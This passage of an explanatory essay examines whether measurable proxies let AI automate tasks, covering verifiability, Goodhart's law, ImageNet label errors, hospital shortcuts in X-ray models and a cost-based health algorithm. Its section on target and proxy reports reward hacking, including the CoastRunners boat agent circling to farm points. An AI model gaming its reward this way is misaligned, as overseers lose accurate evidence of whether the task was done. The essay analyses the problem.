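# "If you can measure it, you can automate it": the principle and the limits of measurable proxies for AI training

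## What the principle says and what it assumes

"If you can measure it, you can automate it" is a rule of thumb about machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to score better on some measure instead of following steps that a programmer wrote out. It means that once people can score a task automatically and cheaply, they can train a system to do it. The exact wording has no traceable author, but in 2025 several economists and AI researchers published close versions of it within a few months of each other.

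If the principle holds, people can guess which work machines will take over next by looking at which work has a score. But a score is usually a proxy for what people want. Training raises the score, and whether it also achieves what people want depends on the task.

### The published versions

*What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate* (Catalini, Wu and Zhang, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, makes the broadest claim about employment, that "any job that can be measured can, in theory, be automated" (quoted in Downes, 2025). It argues that AI systems learn whatever people manage to quantify, and that the technology keeps lowering the cost of quantifying things, so more things become measurable and the systems learn those too. On this account, a job is not safe from automation merely because nobody measures it today. Catalini and colleagues make an exception for human judgement and for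 navigating uncertainty, and they advise business leaders to develop skills that are hard to measure.

Wu (2026) has since given a more careful version in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a public meeting on the future of work. Her headline is still sweeping ("If it can be measured, it can be industrialized"), but in the line below it she requires that people can measure the task and that it has a feedback loop. Wu contrasts this with an older view, in which machines take over repetitive work first and education or prestige protects a job. If she is right, a highly trained specialist whose results are easy to score is more exposed to automation than an unskilled worker whose results are not.

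Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post of July 2025, came at the idea from inside AI research. He starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, and finding out whether it does people any good would take years. From there Wei gets to his law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he calls the relationship a proportional one. He adds a flat forecast, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, for him, has five parts:

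1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible. (Wei calls this low noise.)
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Wei's evidence comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. He writes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. There are therefore hardly any popular but hard-to-score benchmarks to compare with, and it is hard to say how well AI has done on tasks that nobody scored.

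Wei later renamed the law "verifier's rule" and widened it. He explains that the rule doesn't specify how long a solution will take, and that it also covers physical problems, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, if someone builds a way to measure the results quickly and at scale. He also points out that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work beforehand. With an answer key, checking a solution to a hard competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line.

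Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, a post of that November by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, puts the idea into a longer history. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would change, he argues, should have asked which tasks people could specify as a fixed procedure. Typing and bookkeeping were such tasks. Hand-written programs, which he calls Software 1.0, automate "what you can specify". Trained neural networks, his Software 2.0, automate "what you can verify". The test is how far a system can practise the task, and practice needs an environment with three properties:

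- It is resettable, so that the system can start a fresh attempt.
- It is efficient, so that the system can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so that some automatic process can reward each attempt.

For tasks without these properties, Karpathy thinks progress has to come from imitation, which he considers a weaker method, or from skills that happen to carry over from other training. He attributes the "jagged" profile of language models to this: they improve quickly at mathematics and code but lag on work that calls for context and common sense. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers added to language model training in 2025. This method trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code puzzles.

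These authors make different claims. Catalini and colleagues write about jobs, Wei writes about tasks, and Karpathy writes "task/job" without distinguishing the two. Their claims also differ in strength. Catalini and colleagues claim only that automation is possible "in theory." Karpathy offers verifiability as the most predictive single feature of a task, which leaves room for exceptions. Wei's forecast allows an exception only for unsolvable tasks.

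The gap between measuring and verifying seems more important than either of these. Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is right, while measuring something only puts a number on it, which may not indicate whether anything went right. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maths, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can count the minutes, but that leaves open what they show about the videos or the people watching.

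### How a measure becomes a training signal

A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training changes these parameters, and a measure can guide the changes in two main ways.

One way uses labels, which are the recorded answers that come with training examples, such as the word "cat" that a person has assigned to a photograph. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the network's prediction and the label into a single number, where lower is better. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. It would be about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for 0.1. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each parameter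 would lower the loss. It moves each parameter a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the next examples, often millions of times. The steps are the same whatever the labels describe, so if the person mislabelled the photograph, they push the network towards the mistake.

The other way uses reward, a number that a grader gives to something the system has produced. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and it does not have to supply the right answer. It only has to score the answers that come in. This is reinforcement learning: the system makes an attempt, the grader scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple form of the method, each attempt changes the parameters by

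step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of that attempt.

An attempt that beats the average becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. A verifier, an automatic procedure that checks answers, gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The training program then makes the two right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

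Most of the published conditions follow from this arithmetic. The model needs several tries at the same problem, which explains the "resettable" condition. It also needs a great many problems, which explains the "efficient" condition and Wei's requirement that a check take seconds and run in parallel. Wei gives the same reason more generally, saying that networks learn most when they can take many gradient steps and each step carries a lot of signal. A graded score is needed because when all eight attempts fail, partial credit would still distinguish the better failures from the worse. Wei points out that most benchmarks only pass or fail an answer, but that averaging over many examples gives a continuous number. Averaging works for a collection of problems of mixed difficulty, but does not help with a single problem that the model never gets right.

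Developers therefore tend to start with imitation. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes a recipe in which the model copies successful human examples until it succeeds some of the time, then learns from its own attempts. He thinks a system must make this switch to beat its teachers, because copying makes poor use of a model's strengths, which differ from a person's. If he is right, that explains why developers value a reliable score so much more than a pile of good examples, since examples alone tend to keep a system near the level of the people who wrote them.

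Optimisation pressure is researchers' term for how hard training pushes a score upward. It increases with the number of attempts, training steps and candidates to choose from. A check that works well under light pressure may work poorly under heavy pressure.

### Four premises

To get from "people can measure it" to "people can automate it", an argument has to pass through four premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

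1. Someone can score the task.
2. Training can raise the score.
3. A high score means that the system did the task.
4. A system that does the task takes over the job.

Eight cases, from labelled photographs to machine-checked proofs, will test each of them. Some weak points are visible without any case at all.

Scoring is often harder than it sounds. A comment on Karpathy's post, run by the technical publisher O'Reilly, uses the example of Tim Bray, a software developer who read a biography of himself that an AI system had written for the online encyclopaedia Grokipedia. He found some big errors and many subtle ones that only he would have noticed. The facts of Bray's life are verifiable in a sense, but a verification system might have to phone him each time to check them. The comment concludes that verification might turn out to be more difficult than training the models. Wei would probably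 answer that someone can write down the facts once, in advance. That is feasible for one man's biography, but listing the facts for everything that people might ask a model to write about would be a much bigger undertaking than the writing.

Even a perfect measure of success does not guarantee that training can improve performance. Anyone can check a lottery ticket in seconds, but no amount of practice will teach a system to pick winners. Factoring a very large number can also be impossible to learn by trial and error. A computer can verify the answer with one multiplication, but a wrong guess earns no reward and gives no hint about the next guess, so a learner that starts by guessing would never begin to improve. Wei's law allows for this because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That qualification makes the forecast hard to refute, since a defender can respond to any failure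 on an easily checked task by saying that the task was not solvable, or not solvable yet. Wei's claim about ease of training is easier to test, because it implies that AI should solve the more easily checked tasks sooner, among those that are solvable.

Automating a task is different from automating a job, because most jobs combine tasks that come with a score and tasks that do not. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for tasks in O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks, and treats that rating as the task's exposure to automation. The rating assumes that the system does not learn from scratch, which makes many more tasks look feasible than if it did. To compare its results with an older index of exposure, the paper averages that index's task scores for each occupation, weighted by how important each task is.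 Such an average indicates how much of a job AI could learn, but not whether an employer can do without the person who handles the rest. The one task without a score may be why the employer pays for the job at all. Automation also has to make financial sense, and in the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), it happens only where it costs less than the wage.

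### Target and proxy

The remaining premise, that a high score means the system did the task, causes the most problems. Two terms help in discussing it. The target is what people want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target. Labels, rewards and benchmark scores are nearly always proxies.

Wei's list includes the premise under "low noise", a slightly misleading term because noise suggests random errors that cancel out over many attempts. If the check consistently favours one kind of wrong answer, the error does not cancel out. Attempts that benefit from it earn reward, and training makes them more common. Karpathy's conditions are even looser, because "rewardable" requires only that some automatic process gives a reward, even if it rewards the wrong thing.

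OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. To most people, the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting markers along the route, not for getting round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three markers each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

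The game kept score automatically and training raised that score above the human level, so two of the premises held, but the agent did not finish the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system gets a high score without accomplishing the intended task. OpenAI concluded that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which often work well but sometimes do not. It suggested remedies that included learning from human demonstrations and from people's judgements of the agent's play, but acknowledged that such methods might have flaws of their own.

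DeepMind (2020) traces the same failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it has more to learn from. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based scheme assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent only for the change in value from one to the next, so a boat that returns to where it started has gained no net reward. Markers that reappear don't meet this condition, because the boat collects their reward again on every lap.

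Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that something has gone wrong, but faults in other work may be harder to notice. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay that compares its writer's outlook with that of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that people often miss them, using consumer products as evidence. It suggests that a product picked at random will usually turn out, on close inspection, to have faults that its owner never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, the faults don't affect sales, and the manufacturer has no reason to remove them. According to the essay, Christiano thinks such cases are rare. Much of the disagreement about the principle is over how often bad work gets through the check, which surely varies from one kind of work to another.

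A check can reject good answers as well as accept bad ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning and decision-making tasks, counts the two errors separately. It recommends setting two thresholds on a fast check and sending the doubtful answers between them to a slower, more reliable check. In training, rejecting good answers slows learning, while accepting bad ones teaches the system to produce more of them.

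### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem long before it arose in AI training. Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The term "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people make the measure itself the goal. Campbell's law, which arguably came first, similarly holds that the more weight officials put on a social statistic, the more prone it becomes to corruption.

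*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that the phrase "Goodhart's law" had come to cover several different failures, and distinguishes four. In its basic set-up, someone cares about a goal G (the target) but can observe only a metric M (the proxy), and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. The relationship between G and M can then fail in the following ways.

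- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus some error, so whoever selects high scores also selects lucky errors. The winner of a pub quiz probably knows a lot and probably also got a kind set of questions.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the target over the range that people had observed, and selection goes beyond that range. Among wild fruits the sweeter ones tend to be better food, but the sweetest thing in the shop is a bag of sugar.
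- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the target. Holding a match under the thermometer does not warm the room.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims knows which proxy is in use and takes advantage. A restaurant owner who knows that diners go by star ratings buys himself some five-star reviews.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. The boat race looks like a mainly extremal case, because a boat that hits many markers in ordinary play is also making progress around the course, but the agent's circling was far outside ordinary play.

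The regressional variant is the mildest, and the easiest to calculate. Let an item's score be its true value plus an error, M = G + X, where G and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. An item scores 4. What is its true value likely to be? G and X play interchangeable parts in the sum, so on average each contributes half, and the expected true value is 2. The general formula is

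E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)),

where the left-hand side means the expected true value of an item that scores m. If the variance of the error were only a third of the variance of the true values, the item with a score of 4 would have an expected true value of 3. With an error variance three times as large, the figure would be 1.

An unbiased measure overstates by half because truly excellent items are scarce. If both variances are 1, a true value of 4 or more turns up about once in 30,000 items, while a score of 4 or more turns up about once in 430, so luck must have helped nearly all the items that score that high. A more accurate measure reduces the overstatement but removes it only when no error is left, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable.

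This variant is also fairly harmless. An item that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, which is still better than 2, so someone who has to choose should take the top scorer but expect a true value below its score. The proxy still tracks the target, so it is fair to ask whether this should count as Goodhart's law at all. Over-optimisation is worse, because people push a proxy past the point where the target stops improving, and the target begins to fall. That usually requires one of the other variants, or errors with much more extreme values than the bell curve allows. With bell-curve error, a designer can keep raising the score and discount the result, but where over-optimisation is a risk, the designer needs to know when to stop.

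*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, gives reason to doubt that a designer could find a proxy that is safe however hard training optimizes it. A proxy reward function and a target reward function are hackable as a pair if some change in the agent's behaviour raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected target reward. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, and a stochastic policy picks them with certain probabilities. The paper proves that if the agent may adopt any stochastic policy, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable, unless one of them is constant, giving the same reward for everything. Intuitively, probabilities can shift by tiny amounts in any direction, so if the two rewards disagree at all, some tiny shift raises one and lowers the other.

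The result is less bleak if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. The paper shows that there are then always proxies that differ from the target and are not constant, but never reward a switch to a policy that does worse on the target. Even without that limit, the theorem establishes only that a harmful shift exists. Training may never reach it, just as most people who played CoastRunners presumably never thought of circling in the lagoon.

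## Labelled images: from photographs to radiology

A small child can tell a cat from a teapot in a photograph, but for decades nobody could write a procedure that let a computer do it. Researchers got round this by training computers on photographs that people had been paid to label over the internet. Between 2010 and 2017, they cut the error rate on the best-known test of image recognition from 28 per cent to about 2 per cent. Radiologists describe medical images all day, so their work looked like an obvious next candidate for automation.

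### The common task method

Labels were enough for one team to train a system, but for a whole field to improve, teams had to agree on whose score counted. Researchers call the resulting arrangement the common task method. An organiser publishes labelled training examples, and every competing team builds a system for the same task. A neutral scorer then runs the systems on test examples whose labels the teams have not seen, using a metric that everyone knew in advance.

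It came out of American research on speech recognition, when the field had lost most of its credibility. Mark Liberman (2010) tells the story in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer in that field. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter about speech recognition that did even more damage. He complained that researchers kept building elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything from them. He called each project "an experience, not an experiment" and thought that glamour and deceit had blinded both the researchers and their funders.

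Jelinek's group at IBM ran experiments that compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets, using a metric that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the US defence research agency DARPA in 1986, turned this practice into a contest between research groups. Liberman thinks the agency mainly wanted to convince sceptics that it would not fall for glamour again. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily because the task came with its data, and steady small gains justified decades of funding before anyone had a hit product. By 2010, in Liberman's judgement, speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough for many uses, without any major breakthrough.

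So a good score helps train a system, and a few hundred researchers can also use it to see which of their rivals' ideas to copy. In contests of this kind, the error rate tends to fall by a fairly regular percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its creators built it. They searched several image search engines for each noun and its synonyms, in English and in languages such as Chinese and Spanish, and collected the images. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check them.

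The workers saw a batch of candidate images and the definition of one category, and picked out the images that contained such an object, without having to name what each photograph showed. Several workers voted on each image, and it went into the collection only if a convincing majority had picked it. Some categories needed more votes than others. Five people might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat.

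By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories, including 120 breeds of dog. It had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3 per cent.

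This procedure made labelling cheap enough to do on such a scale, but it gave each image exactly one label, which started out as a search term. A picture of a cluttered desk found by searching for computer mice was labelled "computer mouse", whatever else was on the desk.

### Seven years of falling error

The contest allowed for clutter by letting a system make five guesses per image. A system made an error only if the label was not among the five, which gives the "top-5 error". *Top-1 accuracy*, the more common measure today, counts only the first guess. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winning results:

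| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system from before deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

That is an average fall of about 30 per cent a year. The jump in 2012 came from AlexNet, a deep neural network trained by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet learned which visual features to look for from the labelled images, whereas people had designed those features by hand for earlier systems. Within two years all the leading teams used networks of the same type. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

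Reports of "superhuman" vision usually rest on a comparison with a human error rate of about 5 per cent, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people take the test. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute and got 5.1 per cent wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8 per cent of the same images wrong. The second practised on only 100 images and got 12 per cent wrong. Over a third of the first person's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species, and about a quarter from forgetting, or never noticing, that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet did worse than people with small or thin objects, photographs taken through filters, and drawings or toys. The later networks described as superhuman beat people at sorting photographs into these thousand categories, which is a narrower skill than vision in general.

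### Fresh photographs

Competing researchers tuned their systems on the same ImageNet validation images for a decade, so by Goodhart's law their scores should have become a worse measure of the underlying skill. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded over a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before.

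Every model did worse on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83 to 72 per cent top-1 accuracy. On the more lenient top-5 measure it lost 6 points, or about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula fitted the results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 60 per cent on the old images would get about 46 on the new ones, and a model that scored 80 would get about 69, so the better model's lead would grow from 20 points to about 23. If researchers had merely been fitting their systems to the old test images, later models would have gained less on the new set than on the old one, but Recht and colleagues found that they gained more. They could not rule out that reusing the old test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

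They suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder, and checked this using each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. When they built a test set from only the most frequently selected images, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set. All the images in both versions had correct labels, but choosing clearer or less clear examples changed the average score by 14 points, about as much as the range of accuracy among the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

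*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the new images were harder because the researchers had matched them to the originals on selection frequency, which was a noisy measure with only about ten workers judging each image. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional Goodhart. Most pictures that a Flickr search returns are poor examples of their category, and one that gets a high rating from ten people has often got it by chance. The original ImageNet pictures had already been through a selection, so their high ratings were more likely to be accurate. Matching the two sets on their ratings therefore made the new set harder. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average selection frequency was 85 per cent for the old images and 81 for the new. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 points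 of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This supports the principle. Researchers worked hard to improve scores on one proxy for most of a decade, and most of the gains carried over to photographs that no system had seen. I know of few better results for any measure.

### Errors in the labels

The labels themselves held up less well.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators to mark every object that stood out at first viewing and belonged to one of the thousand categories. By their count, about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent show no object from any of the categories.

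That is far from the 0.3 per cent of 2014, probably in part because the second team looked harder. It traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder, a species that looks almost identical. The team had also expected to write its guidelines in advance, but couldn't because new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Wei's first condition, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, holds only roughly even for naming things in photographs.

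Networks that train on such labels learn some of the mistakes. If the images with no valid category are left out, the old label is wrong for 8.6 per cent of the rest, so a system that gave only correct answers could score at most 91.4 per cent on the old labels. EVA-02, the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.3 per cent, even though it got 8.6 per cent of the images wrong by the new labels. It could score that high only by repeating old mistakes, and the published figures imply that it did so on at least a third of the mislabelled images. It may not have learned all of these mistakes from the labels, since a network can also confuse animals that look alike, such as a sidewinder and a horned viper. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored far lower overall, but on mislabelled images that show a single category it was right 46 per cent of the time, against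 36 per cent for EVA-02.

Label errors matter more as models improve. Researchers who want a harder test often collect the images that existing models get wrong, but some of the models' answers are counted as wrong only because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that between 36 and 44 per cent of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled. A higher score on ImageNet-Hard would therefore partly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

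### X-ray labels from written reports

Hospitals keep archives of X-rays, each with a radiologist's written report. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) turned such reports into labels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their software searched each report for disease names and used grammatical rules to discard those the radiologist had ruled out, as in "no evidence of pneumonia". An expanded release had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings. The team expected the labels to be over 90 per cent accurate.

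That accuracy measures how well the label matches the report, and the report is only a proxy for the patient's condition. Radiologists often know why another doctor ordered the scan and what earlier scans showed. Doctors also diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, so the word "pneumonia" in a report may depend on information that is not in the image.

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network called CheXNet on these labels after first training it on ImageNet, a common shortcut called pre-training. On 420 X-rays, CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435 for pneumonia, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.) The answer key came from the radiologists' own readings, which they made without the patients' histories. Both scores are low, which suggests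 that the radiologists agreed little with each other. CheXNet is old, and its scores don't show how well current systems perform, but the way it learned from labels explains the problems that followed.

### The hospital shortcut

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but fell to 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana University.

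About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, but only about 1 per cent of the NIH ones did. A network that could identify where an X-ray came from could therefore infer a lot about the label without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It relied partly on the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

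It is easy to work out how much this shortcut is worth. Mount Sinai supplied roughly 92 per cent of all the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, with ties counting as half. Its AUC is

(1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86.

This program contains no medical knowledge. It would still score higher on the combined test than many networks that do contain some, but it would be useless at a third hospital.

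A network can also learn a shortcut from a single hospital's data. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by putting a tube into the chest. In the NIH collection, many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have the tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for patients without one. A warning would be useful for the second group, who have not yet been treated.

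In both cases the problem would remain even if every label were correct. Training rewards a model for using any clue that predicts the label in the training images, and ordinary test images contain the same clues because they come from the same archive. ImageNet's new photographs had gone through nearly the same process as the old ones, so they did not test for reliance on such clues either.

Better labels and tests do help. Breast screening has a stronger label than a radiologist's report, because a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, compared two ways of reading mammograms in about 106,000 women. In one group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the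 software group had 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. The trial measured results in real patients, which is a much harder test than a held-out set of images.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which would be the autumn of 2026.

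By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Adoption has been slower. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48 per cent of respondents used AI tools, up from 20 per cent in 2018.

Radiology jobs did not disappear. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. According to the *New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, had 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the same newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong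 about the timing but not the direction.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

One explanation is that the software does not work well enough outside the hospitals where its developers trained it. Zech and colleagues found evidence for this, although they studied networks from 2018. Mousa adds that most authorised tools detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. A hospital that wanted to replace the radiologist would need to combine dozens of tools and would still miss the rare diseases that have too few labelled images.

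Regulation and liability are a second explanation, and would apply even if the software were excellent. Regulators authorise most tools to assist a doctor, and ask for stronger evidence before a tool may work alone. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers may cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. In 2022, however, a program called ChestLink was certified in the European Union to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. It passes every doubtful image to a person.

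The third explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa and colleagues, 2013) reports an observational study of radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver, who spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The radiologists also advised other doctors, supervised scans, carried out procedures and taught. The labels in an X-ray archive don't cover that work, so a network that learned every label perfectly would automate one task but leave most of the job to radiologists.

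This explains why the job survives, but not why employment has grown. If software took over the 36 per cent and nothing else changed, hospitals could manage with about a third fewer radiologists. The remaining work would have to increase by 56 per cent to keep all the current radiologists busy. The most likely reason for the growth is rising demand. Populations are ageing, and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper. Mousa points out that the same thing happened when hospitals switched from film to digital images.

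### The case for full automation

Someone who expects machines to take over the whole job can answer each of these points. Developers can train on images from hundreds of hospitals, which makes any one hospital's quirks less useful as a clue. Newer models learn to write entire reports, so they no longer need a separate label for each disease. Laws and insurance contracts can change, and trials like MASAI produce evidence that might change them. Catalini and colleagues would say that people have not measured the rest of the job yet.

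The first three answers seem strong insofar as the obstacle is reading images. A model that learns from reports will still pick up the habits and oversights of the radiologists who wrote them, but follow-up data, such as biopsies and later scans, can correct some of these. The answer about the rest of the job is weaker. Nobody records whether a radiologist gave a surgeon good advice, and the patient's eventual health depends on much besides that advice.

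Employment figures cannot settle whether radiology can be fully automated, because they would look much the same if full automation were impossible or fifteen years away. Better evidence would be a health system that lets software issue reports on abnormal scans without a radiologist and accepts liability for the software's errors.

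## Medical spending as a label for medical need

Many American health systems choose patients for extra care using software trained to predict how much each patient's treatment will cost. Cost is a much less direct measure of a patient's health than the chest X-ray labels, which came from doctors who had looked at the patient's lungs. One such product predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but it gave sick Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

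Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues explained how this happened in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019. Companies seldom let outsiders examine such products, but this team had the software's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records, so they could find the step that went wrong.

### Why the developer chose cost

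The software selected patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would gain the most, but identifying them requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the people with the greatest needs will gain the most, so they only have to predict need. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

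The software used a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race. From these it predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme. If the score was lower but still above the 55th percentile, the patient's own doctor was asked to consider the programme for them.

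Cost was a sensible choice. Insurers record every payment, so the label already exists for every patient, whereas no single number measures a person's health. Sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Most of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

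### The same score for sicker patients

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with the patient's health in the year the score covered, mainly by counting active chronic conditions such as diabetes and kidney failure.

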